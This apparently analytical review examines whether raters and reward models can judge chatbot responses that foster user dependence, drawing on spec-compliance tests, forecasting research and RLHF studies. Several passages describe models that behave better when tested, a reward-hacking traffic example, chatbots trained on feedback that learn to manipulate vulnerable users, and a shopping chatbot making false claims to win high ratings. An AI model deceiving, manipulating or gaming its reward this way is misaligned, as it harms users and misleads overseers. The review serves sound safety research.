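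For self-harm and violence, according to the card, OpenAI now tests Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations. A developer could use the same kind of history to look for dependence. OpenAI also lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations. It doesn't raise the issue for emotional reliance, but if a chatbot could tell tests from conversations with lonely people and behaved better in the tests, its measured compliance rate would overstate how well it complies with real users.

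### Compliance with whole specifications

OpenAI ran these tests itself. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should explain how they make their models follow their specifications and report how far they succeed. Outsiders can also test compliance, as Ahmed and colleagues did. They proposed as a minimum standard that a developer's model should follow the developer's published rules when judged by the developer's own model.

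One study used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements taken from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It collected responses from 16 models by six developers and used judge models to decide whether each response complied. Under the minimum standard, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Google's document was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, so its low score partly reflects testing a model that Google may never have trained on those rules.

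The judges apparently weren't favouring their own companies' models, since the scores changed little when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies. Such favouritism was a risk because a model that fails to recognise a mild form of flattery will both produce it and approve of it as a judge. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because the researchers deliberately selected prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad responses. The models also date from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Anthropic document was its 2023 list of principles, not the 2026 constitution.

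OpenAI's specification asks models to refuse in about a sentence, without preaching, and the researchers found this rule easy to judge. OpenAI's models mostly complied. Most others did poorly, including Anthropic's, even though they followed OpenAI's specification better overall. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had trained its models on the rule and the other companies hadn't, so a precise conduct rule does seem to affect how a model behaves. But the wording in the CPR case was also precise, and judging answers by it penalised helpful ones.

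Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on every part of the Model Spec that applies to text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the rise since GPT-4o comes from testing that model against rules that OpenAI wrote after training it. The drop from 89% to 87% could be due to chance, since with 596 prompts each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

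The 596 prompts cover 225 separate clauses, so each clause, including those on users' relationships, is tested with two or three short conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. In one test, a company has set its bot to write one haiku per reply, and the user asks for three. Writing all three lowers a model's score as much as encouraging someone to drop their friends. None of these tests examines whether a compliant response benefits the user.

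### What general instructions leave out

OpenAI's taxonomy is specific, but many developers have relied on much broader aims, such as making a chatbot helpful, honest and harmless. A reward model trained on these aims might penalise dependence without a separate rule. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues provides some evidence on whether this happens.

A study of 1.5 million conversations measured their "disempowerment potential", meaning their potential to lead a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about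 relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The model's ratings are approximate. In a validation exercise, more than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it in all but the severe cases. The researchers describe the results as a broad picture and not a precise measurement.

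The above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The pattern held for all three kinds of disempowerment and across subjects, so more generous ratings of conversations about relationships don't fully explain it. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

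Users who regretted acting on the chatbot's words gave low ratings, but users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Most of them showed no regret and seem to have gone on believing it. Waiting for a user's later opinion helps only when the user finds out that something went wrong. A developer who trains directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would reward the chatbot for some of these conversations.

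By contrast, picking the response that the reward model scored highest from batches of up to 32 barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The researchers tested this on 360 artificial prompts, which they chose from 3,600 candidates because they most readily drew out disempowering responses. For comparison, they added one artificial selector that always avoided disempowering responses where it could and another that always chose them.

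The avoiding selector shows what selection could have achieved. If half of the responses to a prompt were disempowering, only one batch of eight in 256 would contain no alternative, so a lack of better responses can't explain why the real reward model made so little difference. The reward model could still have scored the responses within each pair differently, since the result would also be flat if it scored the disempowering response higher in half the cases and lower in the other half.

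General instructions do not seem to substitute for a rule about dependence, but they may have offset what users like in the moment. The researchers note that raw user feedback would lead us to expect a reward model that favours disempowering responses, and this one didn't. We can't tell whether the instructions made the difference without testing a reward model trained on user ratings alone. OpenAI's results suggest that a detailed taxonomy changes a model's behaviour much more than general instructions do. The comparison is loose, because the two companies tested different models on different behaviour, and OpenAI measured a finished chatbot rather than the reward model behind it.

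The grader, another language model, makes the result harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes classified responses differently for no apparent reason. Such random errors would push the result towards "no effect" even if there were a real preference. They also found cases where two responses gave the same advice and the grader passed one only because it contained a phrase such as "but you know best".

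In one of their published examples, a user with a deadline, a pile of laundry and no lunch asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One response orders them to eat now and then work for 45 minutes. The other also tells them to eat, but says that they know their own body and asks which option sounds more doable. The reward model scored the directive response 0.838 and the other −0.139. If these scores follow the formula for preference comparisons, the directive response would be preferred about 73% of the time. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the reward model favouring a disempowering response, so it isn't typical.

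The user's request for a decision about lunch could be harmless or a symptom of severe reliance, depending on what they asked on the days before. Many sensible people would side with the reward model here, since the user is tired and will probably be grateful for a decision. But in the real conversations, the researchers found a group of severely reliant users who consulted the chatbot before nearly every action, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, and asked things like whether to shower or eat first. The grader judged only the final response and had no record of what the user had asked on earlier days.

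The experiment doesn't test a rule aimed at dependence. Sharma and colleagues treat reliance as a separate factor that makes disempowerment more likely but doesn't constitute it. Their grader assessed whether the chatbot or the user was making the decision, not whether a response would increase reliance. If a developer trained a chatbot on that grader's verdicts, the chatbot could improve its score by adding "but you know best" to the same instructions, and a user who asks it what to do forty times a day could keep doing so.

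To test a guideline on dependence directly, a developer would have to train two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one with labels from judges who had the guideline and the other with labels from judges who had only the general aims. The developer could then see whether the two models score different responses highest for users who have been asking the same thing for weeks. The test prompts would have to include the conversations from those weeks.

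## How well raters can forecast effects on users

Sceptics are probably right that raters cannot reliably forecast what a response will do to someone they know only from a transcript. But unreliable forecasts can still be good enough to pick the better of two responses, depending on what kind of mistakes raters make.

### What the rater has to predict

When the user who asks every night for help with messages to a partner asks again, the chatbot can write the message (response A) or help the user find their own words (response B). To compare the two, a rater has to imagine the user's future after each response and judge the difference. David Rhys Bernard, a researcher who raised money on the funding site Manifund with *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, calls this an impact forecast. A state forecast, by his definition, only predicts what the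 world will look like, and he notes that most research on forecasting concerns state forecasts. A rater could correctly predict that the user's relationship will be in trouble within a year without knowing whether the chatbot made any difference.

The difference depends on facts that are usually missing from the transcript, such as what the user would do without the chatbot. They might ask a sister for advice, send a clumsy message and learn from the reply, or say nothing. Their history also matters, because someone who has stopped writing their own messages is in a different position from someone who never could. Their other support matters too, because a user without close friends may get most of their practice at difficult conversations from the messages to their partner.

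Raters also can't see how often a user returns, which can change which response is better. Suppose, with invented proportions, that 30% of the people who send this request come back every night, and for them the delayed effects differ by 0.7 in B's favour, as in the original example. The other 70% ask once, and for them the delayed effects don't differ. A's immediate value is 0.2 higher for everyone. A rater who knows these proportions, but not which kind of user sent the message, has to choose the same response for all of them. Choosing B gains 0.5 for each nightly user and loses 0.2 for each of the others, so on average it beats A by 0.01. A rater who knew how often each user came back could choose B for the nightly users and A for the rest, which on average would beat always choosing A by 0.15.

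Raters cannot recover the missing 0.14 through forecasting skill, so telling them that a message is the user's fortieth request of the same kind could help more than hiring better raters.

### Random error and shared bias

Some errors are particular to one rater, who may be tired, misread the prompt, or be influenced by a relative's experience. These random errors fall on both sides of the truth and largely cancel out when a developer trains a reward model on many labels. Collecting more labels does not correct errors that nearly all raters share, as would happen if most people underrate the harm of a warm, fluent response because they can see the warmth but not the harm.

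The message-writing example shows how much of each kind of error a comparison can tolerate. Let k be the share of the delayed difference that raters recover on average, and let b be a shared bias in A's favour. On average, raters then put B ahead by

$$0.7k - 0.2 - b$$

They favour B if this is above zero, which requires

$$k > \frac{0.2 + b}{0.7}$$

| Shared bias | Share of the delayed difference that raters must recover to favour B |
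|---|---|
| 0.2 towards B | Any share above zero |
| None | More than 29% |
| 0.3 towards A | More than 71% |
| 0.5 towards A | Even full recovery produces only a tie |

Suppose raters recover half of the delayed difference and share no bias. They put B ahead by 0.15 on average, so each rater picks B with a probability of only 0.54 under the formula for preference comparisons. But if 1,000 raters judge the pair independently, a majority will favour B about 99% of the time. Under the same training assumptions as before (β = 0.1 and even starting odds), the trained chatbot coaches the user 82% of the time.

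If the same raters share a bias of 0.3 towards A, each picks B with probability 0.46, which would be hard to tell from 0.54 from any one rater's work. A majority of the 1,000 will favour A about 99% of the time, and the trained chatbot coaches the user only 18% of the time.

Random error also makes the chatbot less likely to coach the user. If half of the unbiased raters' labels were random, B would win 52% of comparisons instead of 54%. The lead that the reward model learns would shrink from 0.15 to about 0.075, and the chatbot would coach the user 68% of the time instead of 82%. Another reward can also outweigh a smaller lead more easily, as happened when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training. Still, the chatbot in this example would favor coaching even with a great deal of random error.

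Unreliable forecasts of delayed effects are therefore not enough to prove the sceptic's case. A reward model can be useful even when each rater forecasts poorly, and it can be harmful even when the raters agree closely. The outcome depends on the size of the raters' shared bias relative to the real difference between the responses, and on which response the bias favours. When the real difference is big, as between telling a lonely user to drop their friends and encouraging them to ring one, raters can make large errors and still favour the better response. If the delayed effects differed by 3 instead of 0.7, raters with a bias of 0.3 towards A would need to recover only 17% of the difference.

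A bias also has to affect the two responses differently to change their ranking, so raters can be too optimistic about every user's future without changing it. Raters can also be biased against A. The user who writes to their partner in a second language was slightly better off with ghostwriting (0.9) than with coaching (0.8). Raters who had just read a guideline on dependence might exaggerate the danger of ghostwriting by 0.2 and choose coaching for this user as well.

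### Therapists and students

Therapists have far more information about a client than raters have about a user, because they meet the same person week after week. Hannan and colleagues tested whether therapists could predict which clients would leave therapy worse off than when they started, in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005). The psychologist Michael Lambert, who co-wrote the study, describes it in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals predicted each client's outcome at the end of each session. The researchers checked the predictions against a questionnaire on symptoms, relationships and daily functioning, which clients filled in and therapists did not see. The therapists knew how large a change would count as deterioration and that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate.

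Of 550 clients, 40 deteriorated. The therapists predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction. The experienced therapists, who averaged ten years of practice after their doctorates, didn't identify any of the cases. Choosing 8% of the clients at random would have identified about three of the 40 on average.

The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients (93%), one fewer than if they had predicted that nobody would get worse. Therapists who almost never predict that a client will get worse would also agree with one another almost perfectly. Agreement between experts, such as OpenAI's clinicians, is therefore weak evidence that they can foresee outcomes.

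A statistical method that compared clients' questionnaire scores with their expected progress did much better. Lambert, a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire, reports that the method caught 36 of the 40 cases, while the study's abstract reports 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. Judging the method also requires the number of false alarms, because flagging every client would catch all 40 cases.

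Therapists may even miss deterioration that has already happened. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined therapists' notes from 70 sessions at a university counselling centre. Before each session, the client had reported clearly worse symptoms than at the start of therapy. The therapists noted any worsening in 15 of the 70 cases. In a second group, 41 clients' scores had worsened since the previous session by at least 30 points, more than twice the threshold for a reliable change. Therapists noted the worsening in 13 of these cases. Some may have noticed it without writing it down, but a change that large seems worth recording.

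Raters don't judge their own work, so they have less reason than therapists to be too optimistic. Lambert reports that therapists believe about 85% of their patients do well, whereas measurements in routine care suggest about a third do. Raters also choose between two responses, and optimism that applies equally to both doesn't affect the choice. The therapists, who were optimistic about nearly everyone, might have done better if the researchers had asked them which of two treatments would suit a client.

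The rarity of harm is harder to dismiss. If raters foresaw the danger of ghostwriting as rarely as these therapists foresaw deterioration, in one case out of 40, they would recover only a few per cent of the delayed difference. Even with no bias towards A, they would need to recover 29%.

Students rate their teachers at the end of a course, much as users rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) could compare such ratings with what students achieved later, because the United States Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. Every section of introductory calculus has the same syllabus and exams. The professors divide up the marking by question, so a lenient professor can't raise their own students' scores much. All students, including humanities majors, must then take courses that build on calculus.

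Carrell and West ranked the professors by how well their students did in calculus and by how well the same students did in later courses. Student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the calculus ranking and −0.31 with the later-course ranking. The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the student ratings and seventh for calculus results.

The effects behind these rankings are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their later marks by about 5% of a standard deviation. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.68, but the variances in Carrell and West's statistical model imply a correlation of only about −0.15. The underlying estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence on student ratings is somewhat firmer. Higher ratings were associated with worse later results for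 all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, though only three of the associations were significant at the 5% level.

If ratings of chatbots behaved like this, raters would tend to favor the responses with worse delayed effects on users, and collecting more ratings would not correct the error but only measure the mistaken preference more precisely.

Professors' academic rank, which is easy to observe, was a better guide to students' later learning than the ratings were. Students of associate and full professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers, but better in later courses. Each gap was about 0.7 of the standard deviation between professors. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced teachers may keep closer to the material on the exam. A department would have served students' later learning better if it had ignored the ratings and followed a crude rule, such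 as assigning the most senior professors to beginners. This is encouraging for conduct rules, but nobody could have known that the rule was good without following students into their later courses.

People's first impressions of chatbots may also be too favourable. In the small study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, all 15 changes participants made to their harmfulness ratings were towards more harmful. All 29 changes to clarity ratings were downward, as were 20 of the 23 changes to accuracy ratings. None of these shifts was statistically significant. Random changes could also produce much the same pattern, because people who start near the favourable end of a five-point scale have little room to move except towards the other end. If the pattern is real, people share a bias towards responses that read well at the time.

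### Forecasts of experiments

People who forecast the results of experiments have a better record, and their task is closer to the rater's because they predict the difference an intervention makes. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well.

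This pattern of errors would do little harm in the message-writing example. If raters exaggerated the delayed effects of both responses by half, they would put B's delayed advantage at 1.05 instead of 0.7 and still choose B. It does more harm when raters exaggerate the effect of only one response. That could happen with coaching, which, like a nudge (a small change in how people encounter a choice), is a well-meant attempt to change behaviour. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that even the most experienced behavioural scientists overestimated the effect of nudges. Their bias was still larger than the gap between them and novices.

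Experts might likewise credit coaching with lasting benefits that it doesn't have. This bias would push raters towards the right answer in the nightly case but towards the wrong one for the user writing in a second language.

It isn't clear how much expertise helps. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt found only a slight advantage for academics over other forecasters, and none for experts in the field being forecast. In an earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope found that experts were no better than non-experts at ranking treatments correctly, which is the skill that a preference comparison needs. Clinicians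 may still know things about dependence that other raters don't, but a developer shouldn't assume that experience treating patients makes them better at ranking two responses.

Dependence might take years to appear, and researchers seldom test such long-range forecasts because they have to wait for the results. Bernard shortened the wait by using seven randomised trials that had started years before and whose five-to-ten-year results were about to become available. Forecasters saw only the early results, typically from about two years in, and predicted the later ones, so Bernard could score what was in effect an eight-year forecast within months.

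*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (Bernard and Schoenegger, 2024) covers 25,980 forecasts by 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. In his summary on Manifund, Bernard adds that all three groups were overconfident. These forecasters could extrapolate from real early results, which a rater with a single transcript does not have.

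Researchers have also scored forecasts of how chatbots affect their users, though the trial measured laboratory skills rather than dependence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several language models from the summer of 2025.

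The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the group that also had the models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, which did not differ significantly. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. These groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Only about five people in the internet group and four in the language model group completed all three tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

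All three groups of forecasters overestimated how much the models would help, and a larger panel wouldn't remove an error they all share. Forecasts of dependence may not be wrong in the same direction, because people who overestimate how much a chatbot can teach a novice may also overestimate how much it harms a friendship.

### Whether pooling, training or feedback helps

Pooling forecasts removes random error, which can make them usefully more accurate. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) describes projects in which experts predicted whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. It reports that forecasts from surveys of experts were right 66% of the time on average. Forecasts from prediction markets, where participants trade on the outcome and so respond to one another's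 views, were right 73% of the time. Bernard and Schoenegger also found that combining forecasts helped, but their forecasters still didn't consistently beat the simple benchmarks.

A developer could instead look for the raters who forecast best. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and they identified a group of superforecasters. Greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy, so asking raters how sure they are would be a poor way to choose them. The developer would have to score raters' forecasts against real outcomes, at least for a while, to learn whom to keep.

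General advice about forecasting seems to do little. Bernard and Schoenegger gave randomly chosen participants information about good forecasting practice, the intervention or the local context, and found no evidence that any of it improved their accuracy. Specific evidence about effects looks more useful. Lay people who read a short description of a study predicted with 59% accuracy whether it would replicate. Their accuracy was 67% when they also saw a measure of the strength of its statistical evidence, explained in words. In the German study, Zeidler and her co-authors found that non-experts predicted better when they were given well-calibrated numbers to start from or were paid for accuracy, and that each helped about as much as a university education.

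A rater guideline could include numbers of this kind. For example, it might state that one in five people who had a chatbot write their personal messages every night for three months found it harder to write their own (an invented figure). Raters would then only have to judge whether the user resembled those people. This would probably help raters more than further guidance on the importance of human connection, but someone would first have to observe what happened to those people.

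Feedback about outcomes can correct a large shared error. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with language models would succeed in the laboratory trial. After learning the result, most lowered their predictions, and their median forecast for a repeat in 2026 with newer models was 7%. This doesn't show that they had become better forecasters in general, since they could start from the number they had just learned. Raters who compare chatbot responses get no such feedback, so they may learn as little from years of experience as the therapists seem to have learned about deterioration from ten years of practice.

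Lambert recommends alerting therapists when a client's questionnaire scores suggest that treatment is failing. He reports that these alerts improve results for clients at risk. The alerts are based on what clients report about themselves, so therapists don't need to become better forecasters.

A shared bias is simple to correct once someone has measured it, because it is roughly the same for every rater. If a follow-up study found that raters overvalued nightly ghostwriting by 0.3, the developer could subtract 0.3 from the score of such responses and keep the same raters. But the correction would hold only for responses like those in the study, and training can lead the chatbot to produce new kinds of responses that raters overvalue even more.

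## How training on forecasts can distort them

A developer could check raters' forecasts on the chatbot's current responses, find the forecasts weak but useful, and still go wrong by training on them, because training changes the responses.

### Choosing the best of 32 responses

Suppose a chatbot writes 32 responses to the same message and the developer keeps the one with the best forecast. Let X be the forecast for a response and Y its delayed effect on the user, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If X and Y follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, a response with forecast x has an expected delayed effect of ρx. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the average, so

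$$E[Y_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \times E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_{32})] \approx 2.07\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen response has a delayed effect 0.62 standard deviations better than average. A perfect forecast would raise this to 2.07, so even this weak forecast provides 30% of the possible benefit. With a correlation of −0.1, the chosen response is 0.21 standard deviations worse than average. If raters did as badly as the students who rated their professors at the Air Force Academy (−0.31), it would be 0.64 worse.

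This calculation assumes that the correlation is the same among the best-looking responses as among ordinary ones. Suppose instead that one response in a hundred tells users what they hope to hear. Raters score it four standard deviations above average, but its delayed effect is two standard deviations below average. Among the other 99, the correlation remains 0.3. The correlation across all the responses is still 0.20, so a check on a random sample would look reassuring.

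| Responses to choose from | Delayed effect if the correlation is 0.3 throughout | Delayed effect with one persuasive response in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | −1.90 |

If one response in a hundred is persuasive, a batch of four seldom includes one, but more than a quarter of batches of 32 do, and the persuasive response nearly always scores highest. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the chatbot learns from the responses that scored well, so persuasive ones become more common.

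### When the correlation breaks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in much the same terms. A proxy is a score that correlates with the true goal for the starting model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a model trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the starting model. In their traffic simulation, higher average speeds correlated with shorter commutes as long as cars drove roughly as people do. Cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

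They found the same thing with a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true goal. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true goal. After training with no penalty for straying from that model, it scored 9.16. It scored 16.81 with the usual penalty and 16.94 with a stricter kind. Training with a penalty avoided the collapse but raised the score by at most 0.57. The "true" goal was also a reward model, which a chatbot could learn to exploit too.

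Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a correlation measured before training can guarantee. If ΔX and ΔY are the gains in the proxy and the true goal, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the old, then

$$\Delta Y \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta X - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For the best of 32, ΔX is 2.07 and the square root of χ² is about 3.9. With these values, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the correlation exceeds about 0.85. At a correlation of 0.3, it guarantees only that any loss won't exceed 5.5 standard deviations. Most forecasts won't fail as badly as this worst case, but a measured correlation of 0.3 gives a developer very little assurance about what training will do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by training against a set of plausible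 proxies instead of one. This method still requires every plausible proxy to correlate well enough with the true goal.

The usual penalty also applies to each response separately, so it can miss effects that build up. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated diabetes treatment with a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One model stayed close to the starting model at each step, giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose still ended up far outside the healthy range. Small changes in a chatbot's replies could likewise add up to a large effect on a user over a year. The researchers got much better results by penalising changes in the patient's condition as well as in the doses. A developer would need to know the user's condition to do the same for dependence.

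Harm to a minority of users is also easy to miss. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. A check that averaged over all users could still show a link between good ratings and good outcomes.

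### Foresight and hindsight

The RLHS study by Liang and colleagues is about what happens when a response influences the forecast of its own effects. Let z be the user's state of mind after a conversation, s the state of the world, and EU(s, z) the benefit the user can expect if they then act as a person in state z would. The foresight value is

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = E_{s \sim b(z)}[EU(s,z)]$$

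where b(z) is what the user believes about the world. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = E_{s \sim P}[EU(s,z)]$$

where P comes from a simulator that the chatbot's words haven't influenced. If a chatbot claims that a television has 8K resolution, it raises the foresight value whether or not the claim is true. The hindsight value still takes into account that the user will believe the claim and buy the television, but in the simulated world the television doesn't have 8K resolution.

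A rating given at the end of a conversation is a foresight judgement. Liang and colleagues compared training on such ratings with training on hindsight judgements, made after a language model had simulated the user's decision and its result. The tasks were shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each, the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the user couldn't. The user had one absolute requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The researchers collected 11,000 preference comparisons per task, using Llama-3.1-70B as the user, the judge and the simulator of outcomes.

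They defined true utility so that it didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

In all three tasks, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell. One shopping chatbot trained this way had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have been better off leaving the shop. With hindsight training, the same chatbot had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product information didn't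 specify the television's resolution. The hindsight-trained chatbot correctly recommended the $1,438 television.

The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

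| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were about equally good. These ratings were also much less informative about the chatbot trained on them. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher ratings tended to get higher true utility, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). They could have missed a modest correlation, but this result is what we would expect if training on a forecast weakens its correlation with true utility.

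The study is much weaker evidence about dependence, which it didn't test. Each consequence followed from a single purchase, and a fact about the product determined whether that purchase was good. Participants read pre-generated chatbot answers, and the median participant finished in just under five minutes. Training used simulated customers and simulated outcomes.

Hindsight training also corrected only what the judge could see. In one published failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot described a $950 model as the only suitable one and left out another for $770. The customer bought the more expensive one, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain. Someone who gets nightly help writing messages to a partner is in a similar position, because they will never see how well they would have written after a year without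 it.

### Whether simulated outcomes are enough

Liang and colleagues argue that even inaccurate simulated outcomes can remove a chatbot's incentive to mislead. If the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. To test this, they replaced the simulator with a much smaller model, the one the chatbot was built on. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings. Separately, they found that the simulated judge agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten shopping scenarios, but a judge that agreed only 80% of the time would do the same about one time in ten.

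The argument suits shopping unusually well because a television's resolution doesn't depend on the conversation, so the simulator can leave the conversation out when predicting what the customer will find. A user's dependence on a chatbot, however, results from the conversations themselves. A simulator can't predict what a year of ghostwritten messages does to someone without taking the messages into account, and their wording can then influence the prediction as it influences a rater. A developer could restore some independence by giving the simulator only a bare description, such as "the chatbot wrote the message", but the prediction would then miss any effect that the wording has on the user.

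The simulator would also have to predict how the user changes from one conversation to the next, including whether they practise less, lose confidence or stop asking a sister for advice, and what they would have done without the chatbot. If it wrongly predicted that everyone would learn from coaching, training would favour coaching for everyone, including a user who writes in a second language and needs only a draft. This error would harm that user even if the chatbot were not persuasive.

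Judging slow effects also requires looking far ahead. In the theory behind RLHS, the possible error from stopping after N steps is proportional to γ^(N+1), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, simulating 30 days covers only about 27% of the total weight. Simulating a year covers about 97%, but the longer simulation leaves more room for error.

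Current simulators don't seem ready for this. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three inexpensive language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical methods fitted to real data, but their errors about the effects of the interventions were twice as large. Giving the models examples from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects worse. The models also overstated the link between belief and behaviour, with a correlation of 0.39 in one model's simulations compared with 0.11 among the real participants. A simulated user who says they want to write their own messages might therefore do so more often than a real one would.

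According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), language models tend to overestimate behavioural effects, so some researchers have proposed using them to find the best intervention but not to measure how well it works. This could work despite the overestimates, because comparing two responses only requires putting them in the right order. But when a developer weighs a delayed effect against an immediate one, the size of the delayed effect matters. For the user writing in a second language, coaching had a delayed advantage of 0.1 and ghostwriting an immediate advantage of 0.2. A simulator that more than doubled the delayed effects would wrongly pick coaching.

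It is also hard to make a simulated person change over time. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built simulated versions of real people and asked them questions from different stages of the Covid pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time barely affected their accuracy. The study didn't test how months of chatbot use affect someone, but simulating how users become dependent on a chatbot would require modeling change over time well. The simulated people also varied less than real ones, so a simulation could miss harms that affect only unusual users.

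Simulated users are also easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely objected to the assistant's mistakes. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, overestimated people's overall ratings by 18% of the scale.

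Data from real users can make simulated users more useful for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with different simulated users, then tested the assistants with 283 people. Training with a language model told to play a user brought no detectable gain, with people preferring the resulting assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. When the researchers first trained the simulator on what real users had written, the figure was 58%. The simulated conversations had at most five exchanges, and people judged the assistants straight away. A comparable simulator for dependence would require records of real people over months, so simulation would reduce the amount of observation needed without replacing it.

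### What a guideline can repair

A rater who isn't the user doesn't want the television, so the response can't raise their hopes, and they may be quicker to doubt that a $1,010 set has 8K resolution. But they read the same confident sentence as the customer, and without product information they can't tell that it is false. The simulated judge that produced the immediate ratings in RLHS was in this position.

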